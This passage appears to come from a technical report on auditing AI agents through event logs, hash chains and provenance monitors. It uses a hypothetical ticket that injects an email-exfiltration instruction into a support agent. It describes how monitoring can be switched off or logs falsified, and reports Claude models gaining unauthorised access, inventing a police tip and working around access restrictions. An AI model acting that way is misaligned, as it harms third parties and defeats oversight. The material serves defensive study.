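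Most logs also contain token counts. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) used them to infer the language into which a model was translating. The number of bytes per token varies by language. Combined with the ratio of output length to input length across up to 50 requests, it identified the language with an average precision of 77% to 83%, depending on the model.

Claude Code's default events include the response's length in characters and the number of output tokens, linked by a shared request identifier. Someone reading those events might be able to use the ratio of characters to tokens to guess which language an employee uses, and from that the employee's likely nationality. The ratio would be noisier than in the study because the character count leaves out tool calls and hidden reasoning, which the token count probably includes.

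Zhang and colleagues also found that models write longer explanations for some answers than for others. When the examples in the prompt strengthened this tendency, the token count revealed the model's classification of a text with a success rate of 72% to 87%. If the support agent wrote longer replies when it refused a refund, a reader could guess from the token counts which customers it had refused.

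The accuracy figures from Pouryousef and colleagues probably overstate what a stranger could infer from a log, because their attacker had labelled examples of every kind of task in the test. But a log is easier to analyse than intercepted traffic, since its events are already sorted by session and free of network noise. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes an attack that first identifies an agent from its encrypted traffic and then infers facts about the user from the kind of agent. Most logs include the agent's name, so someone reading them can skip the first step. An entry showing that an employee opened a debt-advice agent reveals something private, whatever the employee typed.

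The company can put both token counts and text lengths into bands, and round times to the nearest second. Rounding could hide whether the agent read c-7 before the model proposed the email, so each event would also need a sequence number within its session. A rounded time is normally enough to find the matching entry in the mail service's log.

### A separate store for the text

Some investigations will still need the raw text. A content store keeps it apart from the event stream, with tighter access controls and a short retention period, and events refer to it by identifier. OpenTelemetry recommends this arrangement for production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes. It considers storing text inside spans better suited to cases such as testing, where volumes are manageable. As of April 2026, it had not defined a common format for the references, so each company had to choose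 its own.

If an operator sets Claude Code's raw-bodies switch to a folder, Claude Code writes each complete request and response to a file there and includes only the file's path in the event. An index links the files to the session's messages without copying any text. The path can still include a person's name. Anthropic leaves collecting and protecting the files to the operator.

For s-41, the harness would save the ticket under a random identifier, such as x-204, and add that identifier to the content-read event. The identifier should not be a hash of the text, because anyone with the event could then test guesses against it. An investigator who needs the ticket would ask the store for x-204, and the store would record the request:

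```
event          content access
text           x-204
requested for  content-read event, s-41, step 1
reader         analyst e-31
reason         injection investigation
approved by    manager e-12
result         text shown
```

This record contains no text either. It lets the company notice an analyst who usually opens five texts a week and suddenly opens 3,000. The store should also log refused requests, and the analysts who use it should not be able to edit its access log.

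Storage is unlikely to limit how long the company keeps the text. If it logged a million texts a day, each the size of c-7, they would take up about 2.3 GB a day, or 69 GB over 30 days. To limit the damage from a leak, the company could delete most text after 30 days but keep text for 180 days if the tool policy refused a call in the same session. That would include c-7. The company would have to apply this rule before the 30 days are up, and a legal duty to preserve or erase data may override it.

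Deletion needs its own records, because a scheduled job can fail without anyone noticing. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after 30 days by default, and can log an event with the number of files it deleted and the number it failed to delete. The job runs only if someone starts Claude Code, so an unused laptop keeps its transcripts. It also pauses if Claude Code can't safely determine the retention period, and the event then includes the reason. The company could log the same kind of event to check that its content store is being emptied.

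The store should delete text by age, without checking whether an event refers to it. OpenTelemetry says that a library's upload function should run even when the library doesn't keep the span, as happens when a company saves only a sample of its traces. The store could then hold texts that no event refers to, and a deletion job that worked from the event stream would miss them. Copies in backups should also be deleted by age. If the store encrypts each text with a separate key and keeps the keys out of the backups, deleting a key makes every copy of that text unreadable. The event for c-7 would keep its labels, keyed hash and reference, but the reference would no longer lead to readable text.

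## Can the records be trusted to be true and complete?

Every record of s-41 so far comes from the harness. An investigator who relies on record d-3, the refusal of the email, assumes that the harness recorded everything that happened, that the records are correct, and that nobody has changed the log since. A tamper-evident log lets the investigator check only the last of these assumptions.

### Where to record

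The harness runs the tools, so it has direct evidence that `read_ticket` returned ticket c-7 before the model proposed the email. Surapani and colleagues use the tool call as their unit of analysis because it has to bring together identity, permission and the origin of the data.

A model's own list of the sources behind a tool call is much less reliable evidence, because the model can be wrong, or c-7 can contain an instruction to name the employee's request as the only source.

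The harness has blind spots too, and two other recording points can cover some of them:

| Recording point | Records | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Content read, labels, proposed calls, refusals, results | What a program does after the harness starts it; anything that bypasses the harness |
| Gateway | Requests to one outside service, whichever program sent them | What the agent had read; calls refused earlier; other routes out |
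| Operating system | Programs started, files read and written, network connections | Why the agent acted; what happens on other machines |

A gateway is a service that every request of a given kind must pass through, such as the company's mail gateway. *aiAuthZ* (2026) goes further and moves the tool policy to a separate machine. In its design, the agent's machine holds neither the policy nor the keys, and the outside service records every decision.

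Recording in the operating system matters most for agents that can run commands. If the support agent had a shell tool and ran a script, the harness might record only one successful call, whatever the script did. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records such activity with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. In one test, a hidden prompt on a web page made a coding agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events between the page and the transmission and merged them into 37.

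*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of recording with Langfuse, a tool for tracing applications. In the test, a script started by the agent wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine later read it. Langfuse recorded the prompts and model calls but not the later read. Agent-Warden recorded the whole chain in all 30 runs of each configuration, but nothing about the prompts. It also misses files that programs read through shared memory, and its markers on files are lost after a restart.

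Delayed actions are harder to trace to the model response that caused them. AgentSight follows only programs descended from the agent, and relies partly on actions happening within half a second of a model response. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent install a scheduled job that later connected to an attacker's address. Their analysis was that AgentSight would have missed the link because the system's scheduler started the job. AgentLoupe labels each file the agent writes and passes the label to any program that opens it, which let it trace the connection back to the original model exchange. The paper's evidence is two case studies, and it does not measure how often labels spread too far or get lost.

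System-level recording slowed the tested tasks by 0.2% to 3.5% with Agent-Warden, 2.9% on average with AgentSight and up to 8.0% with AgentLoupe. AgentSight and AgentLoupe read model traffic before encryption, so a company that installs either one is collecting raw prompts again, which Agent-Warden avoids.

### How events go missing

Sampling discards events by design. A tracing system that keeps one trace in ten loses the record of nine attacks in ten. If it instead samples events independently at the same rate, it keeps both the reading of c-7 and the refusal of t-3 only 1% of the time. Security events should therefore be exempt from sampling.

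Export can also fail. Most software sends events in batches and drops them if the receiver stays unavailable for too long. Claude Code versions 2.1.191 to 2.1.211 sent some exports without a declared length, and Anthropic reports that Azure Monitor and other receivers rejected them. If a script supplies the login details for the export and that script fails, the company receives nothing from the session until the script works again.

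A crash loses any records still in memory, which are usually the most recent ones. The harness can limit this loss by writing a start event to disk before it runs each tool.

Some omissions are deliberate. For each prompt, Claude Code logs at most 100 mentions of agents and 100 of resources on tool servers. Later mentions still work but are not logged. It also does not pass its export settings to the programs it starts, so a program that produces its own telemetry may send none of it to the company. AgentLoupe is a good example to follow because it marks incomplete captures with the flags `truncated` and `bytes_lost`. Any recorder that drops or shortens something should record how much was lost.

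### Sequence numbers and paired events

The harness can make many losses visible by numbering its events and writing one when each call starts and another when it ends. For the first two calls of s-41, that gives four events:

```
1   start   t-1   read_ticket
2   end     t-1   completed
3   start   t-2   search_crm
4   end     t-2   completed
```

Each check catches losses that the other misses:

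| What went wrong | Events left | Sign of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Event 2 lost | 1, 3, 4 | A number is missing, and t-1 never ends |
| Event 4 lost | 1, 2, 3 | No number is missing, but t-2 never ends |
| Events 3 and 4 lost | 1, 2 | None |
| `search_crm` ran outside the harness | 1, 2 | None |

A closing event that records the session's last event number would expose the loss of events 3 and 4. If the harness crashes before writing the closing event, its absence is a warning. Neither would show a call that bypassed the harness, because the harness never numbered it. Only another record, such as the customer database's log, can reveal that call.

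The harness has to number events before it samples or exports any of them, or the remaining events will look complete even if some were dropped. For a refused call, the decision record can serve as the start and the "not run" execution event as the end.

Claude Code numbers events with a per-process counter that does not reset when a user clears the conversation and the session gets a new identifier. A session can therefore begin at event 58 with nothing missing, so a check for gaps has to cover the whole process instead of a single session.

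### A hash chain over s-41

Sequence numbers help against accidents, but anyone who can edit the log can renumber it. A hash chain makes edits harder to hide by including each event's hash in the next one. The harness, or a separate logging service, builds it as follows:

1. It starts from a fixed value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word "GENESIS".
2. It writes the event's fields in a fixed order and format, so that the same event always produces the same bytes.
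3. It joins the previous hash, the sequence number and those bytes, and hashes the result.
4. It stores the new hash with the event and uses it as the previous hash for the next one.

If eᵢ is event number i and ‖ means joining end to end, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ eᵢ).

H can be an ordinary hash such as SHA-256, without the secret key that protects the content fingerprints, so an auditor can check the chain without the company's key. Four of the events in s-41 might form this chain (with invented, shortened hashes):

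| i | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Content read: c-7, untrusted | GENESIS | `a1f0` |
| 2 | Injection signal i-1: score 0.62 | `a1f0` | `5c7e` |
| 3 | Content read: output of t-2, private | `5c7e` | `90bd` |
| 4 | Tool decision d-3: refuse | `90bd` | `e2a4` |

Suppose someone changes the score in event 2 to 0.02. The event's hash is now `3b19`, which doesn't match the stored `5c7e`. If they replace the stored hash too, event 3 still lists `5c7e` as the previous event's hash. To hide the change, they have to recompute every hash from event 2 onwards, which takes a fraction of a second.

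Deleting event 4 is even easier. Events 1 to 3 still form a perfect chain, and nothing in them indicates that a fourth existed.

An auditor can detect a shortened or rewritten log if someone else holds the original's latest hash, `e2a4`. The company could send the latest hash every minute to storage that the agent's administrators cannot alter. The shortened log ends in `90bd` and the rewritten one in some other value, so neither would match the stored hash. An editor could still remove events written since the last copy undetected, so the interval between copies limits how much can disappear.

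Chains also have to work with deletion rules. *aiAuthZ* computes each row's hash from fingerprints of the content, so the service can erase the encrypted text and still verify the chain. It then records the erasure as another event in the chain. The company's content store allows the same thing.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined a chain of this kind with a fixed schema for agents' actions and measured the result. Each event has eight fields, which for t-3 would contain:

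| Field | Value for t-3 |
|---|---|
| Intent | `send_email` and its proposed arguments |
| Policy evaluation | Refused under support-tools, version 12 |
| Human approval | None |
| Execution | Not run |
| Effects | None |
| Context provenance | c-7 and the output of t-2, with content hashes; production system |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and its email tool |
| Delegation provenance | None, since no other agent asked for the call |

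The context field links the decision to what the agent had read, which the shared formats don't do, but it has no trust label.

"Intent" here means only the action the model proposed. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models and versions, it can expose private or proprietary material, and providers' contracts may forbid logging it. The action's arguments go into a separate encrypted store, and the log keeps their hash. Each event has its own key, so the company could show an auditor three of 1,000 events without decrypting the rest.

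After every 100 events in the main tests, the recorder sealed a batch. It hashed the events in pairs, then hashed those results in pairs, and so on until one value remained. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and its final value is the root. To prove that one event belongs to a batch of 100, the company needs to supply only seven other hashes. If Mₜ is the root of batch t, the recorder computes

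Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

and publishes Rₜ on a public blockchain, a step called anchoring. No event content goes there.

The complete system took a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more because the recorder was preparing and signing a blockchain transaction. At assumed fees, anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event a second, an attacker who took over the machine could rewrite about the last 100 seconds.

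To test detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, including the last two:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show different histories to different people | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

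The 90% figures result from the deletion problem in s-41. The chain caught changes to the first nine events but missed changes to the final one. The perfect score for batches depends on the checker still having the hashes from when the recorder sealed the batch. An attacker who controlled the machine could rebuild those hashes too, unless another machine had a copy.

The schema also helped with searching. In one simulated incident, a text search for policy checks returned 79 events, of which only one was relevant. A search on the policy field returned only that event.

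Most companies won't need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain and write-once storage are enough for internal audits. They recommend public anchoring for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party to hold the hashes. They did not test anchoring against cheaper alternatives such as signed digests or timestamping services.

### An intact record can still be false

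A hash chain preserves mistakes and lies as well as facts. If the harness had wrongly labelled c-7 "trusted", every hash would still verify.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding harness and made the harness falsify its own records, leaving out a model reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification, but an independent record kept outside the harness exposed every falsification.

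They also found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, leaves some tool calls out of its records. It accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model. In each of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited, only the harness wrote the log, so a company using one of them would have no second record to compare it with.

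Reading a log closely doesn't reliably reveal whether its records have been altered. The model that was best at telling the difference flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that checking a single log, however thoroughly, cannot replace a second source. Suppose the company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. In one possible history, the agent sent three emails, all approved. In another, it also sent a fourth without approval, and the harness left it out of the log. The harness's log is identical in both histories, so any check that uses only this log gives the same result for both. If it confirms the claim in the first history, it also wrongly confirms it in the second. Signatures and outside copies of the latest hash don't change this, since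 they cover only the events that the harness recorded.

Disproving the claim takes less. One authentic email is enough if a complete, independent approval log contains no approval for it.

Comparing the log with the mail gateway's records would reveal the fourth email but might not explain it. In Zhao's worked example, the agent could have sent the email through a route that wasn't logged, the log could have lost the entry, or a person could have used the same account. Zhao would leave the email's status undecided until another record identifies the sender. The company could more easily rule out a person's use of the account if it gave the agent a separate one.

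Dai and colleagues tested a second, fuller record. A proxy logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and another recorder logged programs and file changes. They compared this record with the harness's own on 84 runs, using rules fixed in advance, and detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. The check for invented or changed entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls also matched the proxy's byte for byte. Such copies would help if someone suspected the company of editing both records.

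Two records can contain the same false information. When the harness changed a failed test into a pass before showing it to the model, the false result also entered the proxy's record. The recorder for programs exposed the change in all 11 cases because it had logged the test program's real exit code. The mail service's log would provide a similar check for the support agent.

The proxy's record contains complete prompts, so it carries all the risks of raw capture. A company could avoid storing the prompts by having both writers compute a keyed hash of each message and comparing the hashes. This would flag any difference, including harmless changes in formatting.

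### Who can switch the recording off

An attacker who can change the harness's settings may be able to turn logging off instead of editing the log. This can be complicated to prevent. Claude Code, for example, ignores any attempt by a code repository's settings file to turn telemetry on, redirect it or add content to it, but the file can still turn off logs, metrics or traces by setting the relevant exporter to `none`.

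If a company turns on logging only in each developer's personal settings, a setting in a hostile repository could stop Claude Code from logging the session when a developer opens that repository. The repository's setting has no effect if the same variable is already set in the company's managed settings, in a settings file named at launch, or in the environment that starts Claude Code.

A company has to lock both the log destination and the exporter in managed settings, which apply to all its users. Setting the destination makes Claude Code remove competing destinations that developers have chosen, but developers can still disable the logs or print them to the screen unless the company also sets the exporter. Before version 2.1.217, a developer could also redirect a single signal away from the company's collector. Cloud sessions need their own configuration because a settings file on employees'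 computers doesn't cover them.

The company should also check for sessions that logged no events. Claude Code sends a session count through the metrics signal, so a counted session with no events suggests that someone turned off only the logs. If a repository turned off both logs and metrics, the company could still compare its event stream with the model provider's usage records.

### What NIST has asked for

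The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet set requirements for agent logs. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a draft concept paper for a possible project on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper asks how agents can log their "actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to link those actions to a person's authorisation. It also aims to track where prompts and other input came from so that policies can take their origin into account, which is the purpose of the trust label on c-7.

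A hash chain can reveal tampering with a log but can't prevent it. The log can record the action a model proposed, but not what the model or its user intended.

The comment period for the paper ended on 2 April. NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments and is taking further feedback on a rolling basis, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (which uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI"). The centre has not yet drafted a project description.

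NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on those comments, recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, linked to the person or system operating it, instead of letting it borrow a user's account.

Zhao reports that an internet standards draft from September 2026 requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields, but none of them holds arguments such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields could show that the support agent asked to send an email, but not that the customer list was going to a stranger.

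## What can an investigator detect and reconstruct from metadata alone?

If the records of s-41 are complete and unaltered, an investigator can use them to reconstruct what happened and in what order, without the text in the content store. The records don't show what ticket c-7 said, or whether it made the model propose the email.

### Joining the three events

The investigator starts from the refusal and works backwards. Decision record d-3 lists the items in the model's input. Their identifiers lead to the content-read events and the detector's signals, and the call identifier leads to the execution event:

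```
find decision d-3 in session s-41
for each item x in d-3's list of items in the input:
    find the content-read event   where session = s-41 and content = x
    find the injection signal     where session = s-41 and content = x
find the execution event          where tool call = d-3's tool call
sort everything by sequence number
```

The query returns two rows (the second score is invented, like the rest of the incident):

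| Item | Brought in by | Labels | Detector's score | Later call | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-7 | t-1, `read_ticket` | untrusted, public | 0.62, below threshold | t-3, `send_email` | refuse | not run |
| Output of t-2 | t-2, `search_crm` | trusted, private | 0.04, below threshold | t-3, `send_email` | refuse | not run |

These rows show that the ticket was in the input before the model proposed the email, and that the harness didn't run the refused call. That is enough for the company to contain the incident without reading the ticket's text. It can block other agents from reading the ticket, look up every session that read it, and check whether the customer list was sent out another way.

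But the same rows would appear if c-7 were an ordinary complaint and the employee had asked the agent to send the list to an outside accountant, or if the model had picked the wrong address from the customer records.

One more field would help separate these cases. When the model proposes an email, the harness can search each input item for the recipient's address and log only the identifiers of the items that contain it. If the address appears only in c-7, the employee probably didn't supply it. The harness has to run this search when the model proposes the email, because nobody can search a ticket after its text is gone.

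The investigator must open the content store when the answer depends on what a text meant. For example, only a ticket's wording can distinguish a customer's honest request to "please copy in my accountant" at a given address from an instruction to send out the customer list. The investigator must also read the employee's request, because it determines what the agent had permission to do.

### From sequence to cause

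Reading the hidden instruction would make it very likely that c-7 caused the email, but the company can go further and test it. It can rerun the session many times with simulated tools, half the time with the original ticket and half with the instruction removed. If p₁ is the share of runs with the instruction in which the model proposes the email, and p₀ the share without it, the instruction's effect is

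p₁ − p₀.

If the model proposed the email in 14 of 20 runs with the instruction and in none of 20 without it, the effect would be 0.7. The test needs the full text of the input and the same model version and settings. It measures how the model tends to respond, so it can't prove what happened in the run the company is investigating.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) applies this kind of test to a real incident. It covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security evaluations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. To test how much believing this mattered, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater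 chance of real harm. A mistaken belief in the simulation therefore can't be the whole explanation, which event metadata alone could not have shown.

### Four detection rules that need no text

The same fields can raise alerts while agents are running. These four rules use only labels, fingerprints, identifiers and outcomes:

| Rule | Condition | In s-41 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive call after an untrusted read | The agent reads untrusted content, then proposes a call that sends, pays or deletes | Fires at t-3 |
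| New destination after an untrusted read | The agent reads untrusted content, then proposes to contact an address or site that no agent has used in 90 days | Fires at t-3 if the address is new |
| Refusals, then another tool | The policy refuses two calls, then allows a call to a different tool | Doesn't fire |
| One fingerprint in many sessions | At least five sessions in a week read the same untrusted text | Fires if enough other agents read c-7 |

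A support agent answers most tickets by email, so the company has to narrow the first rule to sessions that also contain private data and to recipients other than the ticket's contact. Requests to send an invoice to someone else will still trigger the rule.

New customers set off the new-destination rule. If the company handles 500 tickets a day and one in ten comes from a new contact, the rule raises about 50 false alerts a day. Changing the hash key every month would also make every old address look new, so the harness should check whether an address is new before hashing it and log "first use" as yes or no. The rule misses stolen data sent through a service that staff use every day, such as a file-sharing site.

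The tool-switching rule also flags good behaviour, such as when an agent is refused twice and then saves a draft for an employee to review. The company should exclude from the rule any tools that only read data or ask a person for help. A badly written policy can also produce a burst of these alerts, which is easy to recognise because the same policy rule appears in all the decision records. In s-41, the tool-switching rule misses t-5 because the agent used `send_email` again, with the same attachment and a different recipient. Matching the attachment's fingerprint, as described earlier, covers that case.

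Repeated fingerprints are often innocent. Automatic replies, form letters and a ticket that five employees open in turn all produce them. An attacker can also avoid the rule by changing one character in each copy. It becomes more useful when combined with refusals. Suppose that 2% of sessions contain a refusal, and that four of the six sessions that read c-7 do. If the sessions were independent, the chance of four or more refusals in six would be

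15 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98² + 6 × 0.02⁵ × 0.98 + 0.02⁶ ≈ 0.0000023,

or about two in a million. But six sessions that read the same ticket aren't independent. If a customer honestly asks for something that the policy forbids, the policy may refuse it all six times. The calculation shows that something about c-7 leads to refusals, not that the ticket is an attack.

### Agent-Sentry's graph of where values came from

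Much better results are possible when a system combines many such signals and tracks each argument separately. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, published in March, tested a defence that learns what an agent's normal runs look like and blocks actions that don't fit. It works mainly from a provenance graph, which has a node for the user's prompt and for each tool call. An arrow means that one node supplied the value of an argument in a later call. For s-41 the graph would look like this:

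```
user's request --- ticket number ---> t-1 read_ticket
t-1 read_ticket --- recipient ------> t-3 send_email
t-2 search_crm --- attachment ------> t-3 send_email
```

Each argument also has a tag showing whether the model copied its value exactly, derived it from the source, or generated it. Operators classify each tool in advance as trusted retrieval, untrusted retrieval or action, and Agent-Sentry checks only the actions.

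Agent-Sentry has the model report the sources itself by adding instructions to the system prompt and extra fields to each tool's definition. It removes those fields before the tool runs. Because such reports are weak evidence, Agent-Sentry also compares argument values with the text of earlier untrusted results. This comparison could expose a false report, such as the model attributing the recipient to the employee's request when the address was in c-7. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that their checks still depend partly on the model's reports.

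A proposed action then passes through up to three layers:

1. A classifier examines the graph. One version learns from labelled runs and uses 17 features, such as the fraction of arguments from untrusted sources. It allows the action if the estimated probability of an attack is below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and otherwise passes it on. The other version uses hand-written rules.
2. An allowlist, built from earlier harmless runs, covers values such as recipients and account numbers. An action passes if its values are on the list and come from sources that Agent-Sentry can verify. It can't check free text such as an email's body, which changes every time.
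3. A language model judges whatever remains. It reads the user's prompt, the proposed action, the reported sources, some earlier calls, and a short excerpt from each untrusted result that supplied a value.

The rule-based version is directly relevant to the company's four alerts. Sequeira and colleagues wrote eleven simple detectors for it, one of which warns when an argument comes from a tool that never supplied it in harmless runs. Every detector for anomalies fired on some harmless actions, and every detector for normal behaviour fired on some malicious ones, so the researchers searched for combinations of at least two detectors that appeared in attacks and never in harmless runs. The company could do the same with its own rules once it had enough labelled sessions.

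### How well it works, and how much text it uses

Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry on recorded runs of seven agents, including agents for banking, shopping and work on GitHub. Their own benchmark contains 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 successful attacks. They also used 126 harmless runs and 544 attacks from two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

| Runs used for testing | First layer | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
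|---|---|---|---|
| Their benchmark, new tasks | Learned | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Their benchmark, new tasks | Rules | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, held-out runs | Learned | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, held-out runs | Rules | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, fitted only on their benchmark | Learned | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, fitted only on their benchmark | Rules | 79.1% | 95.0% |

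In the abstract, Sequeira and colleagues report higher figures for AgentDojo and AgentDyn, where their rules allowed 95.1% of harmless runs and blocked 94.3% of attacks. They fitted and tested those rules on the same runs, so the held-out results are a better guide to performance on new traffic.

Attack detection remained strong on unfamiliar runs, but the learned version blocked about a third of the harmless ones. One reason is that prompts in the older benchmarks often tell the agent to take every important value from a file, and a classifier trained on more specific requests can mislabel this as an injection. A company would therefore need records of its own agents' normal work. Even the best result, which blocked 3.6% of harmless runs, would interrupt 360 tasks per day at a company with 10,000 harmless daily sessions.

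An attack's structure changes less than its wording. Sequeira and colleagues phrased the injections in three ways on the two older benchmarks, and the blocking rate stayed between 90.8% and 92.3%. But they replayed recorded runs, so they didn't test attackers who study the defence and imitate normal runs. They concede that a careful imitation could get through.

With the learned classifier, only 3.1% of decisions reached the language model. Without the language model, the first two layers allowed 93.7% of harmless runs and blocked 96.3% of attacks, counting only the runs they could decide. The full system, measured on all runs, allowed 96.4% and blocked 96.8%, so reading excerpts let more harmless runs through and stopped slightly more attacks. The language model alone allowed 98.0% and blocked 95.4% with a tuned prompt, but allowed only 82.0% and blocked 75.5% with an untuned one.

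This doesn't mean that ordinary metadata is enough for 97% of decisions. The first two layers never interpret the text, but they do search it for argument values, and the allowlist contains real addresses and account numbers. An investigator with only labels, times and hashes couldn't repeat those checks later. The company could get much of the benefit by having the harness make the comparisons during the session and add the results to each decision record:

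```
recipient found in         c-7
recipient in user request  no
recipient used before      no
attachment found in        output of t-2
```

These fields are the strongest text-free record that Agent-Sentry's results support, and computing them takes only a few string searches per call. The first two layers together added less than 10 milliseconds to a run, while each use of the language model took 1.2 seconds on average.

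### Cases that need an excerpt

Some attacks have the same graph as legitimate work. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the bill in `bills.txt`, and the agent takes a new account number from the file. The number comes from an untrusted source and isn't on the allowlist, but the user did ask for this payment. If an attacker adds a line to the file telling the agent to use a different account, the graph doesn't change. Sequeira and colleagues give the language model an excerpt around the number so it can check whether the number belongs to the bill itself or to an added instruction.

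Agents that routinely take values from outside content produce more of these cases. Shopping agents normally copy product details from search results, so 15.0% of the shopping agent's decisions needed the language model, compared with 1.0% of the banking agent's.

The excerpt isn't always enough either. A forged invoice can look just like a real one, with the attacker's account number in the usual place and no suspicious instructions. To catch it, an investigator would have to compare that number with the supplier's known account number, which is in neither the metadata nor the transcript.

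Agent-Sentry also can't detect an attack that only changes what the agent writes to the user. If c-7 made the support agent put a phishing link in its answer to the employee, the agent wouldn't need a tool call, and the event stream would contain nothing unusual after the untrusted read.

The comparison by Sequeira and colleagues didn't test investigators with and without transcripts. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets related to agents' traces, and none evaluates the complete chain of provenance. None of the 26 could settle how much an investigator loses by giving up the text, although real incidents provide rough evidence. The catalogue isn't exhaustive, so a suitable test may exist elsewhere.

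### A false police tip, found after 72 days

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described several kinds of unintended action by Claude models on real websites and servers. In one case, with no attacker involved, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for tips.

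The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports.

Event metadata could have supplied some of the findings:

| Finding | Would event metadata be enough? |
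|---|---|
| The model submitted a form to a police website on 18 July | Yes, if the harness logs the site and separates form submissions from other clicks |
| It had read the page first | Yes |
| The instructions didn't forbid form submissions | No, unless each instruction was also a rule with its own identifier |
| The tip was invented | No |
| The police system marked the tip as spam | No; this needed the police's records |

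Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description". Anthropic noted that the website gave no description of the perpetrator, so an investigator needs the text of both the tip and the page to see that the model made this up.

The new-destination rule would have fired that same night, but it would also have fired on nearly every other form the model submitted, because the test sent the model to random sites. To pick out this form, Anthropic would have needed another field for the kind of site, with values such as "police" or "government". That field could have shortened the 72 days considerably, since a reviewer would only have had to look at the few forms sent to sensitive sites.

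The delay also exposes a weakness in the retention schedule suggested earlier for the content store, which deletes most text after 30 days but keeps it for 180 if the policy refused a call. No rule prohibited the form, so unless the policy refused another call in the session, the store would have deleted the tip's text on 17 August, six weeks before anyone looked for it. An investigator could have learned from the remaining events that the model sent something to the police, but not what it sent. The store should therefore also keep text for 180 days when an allowed call sends something to a new outside destination.

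Anthropic's report also covers cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. An investigator could flag many of these from the order of outcomes alone, by looking for an access error from a website followed by a successful request for the same data. For this, the company would have to log refusals from outside services as well as those from its own policy. The investigator would then need the text of the requests to tell whether the model had worked around the restriction or obtained permission.

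### Searching 481 million transcripts

A company that has the text but no reliable index of what its agents contacted can overlook relevant transcripts, as Anthropic did when it searched for the September incidents. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from security evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, one of which contained an incident from January 2026.

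Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The first stage searched the transcripts' text for addresses, which approximated a metadata query. If every session had included a network record listing outside destinations, Anthropic could have selected the sessions that connected to the internet instead of those whose text mentioned an address. The address scan removed 98% of the transcripts, but finding four incidents still required reading millions of the rest, because a connection to an outside address is usually harmless.

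Destinations are even less informative when an agent has permission to use the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. An event stream could have flagged these runs only if the testers had listed the systems in scope, so that the harness could check each destination against the list. Anthropic used the transcripts to study what the behaviour revealed about the model.

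### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

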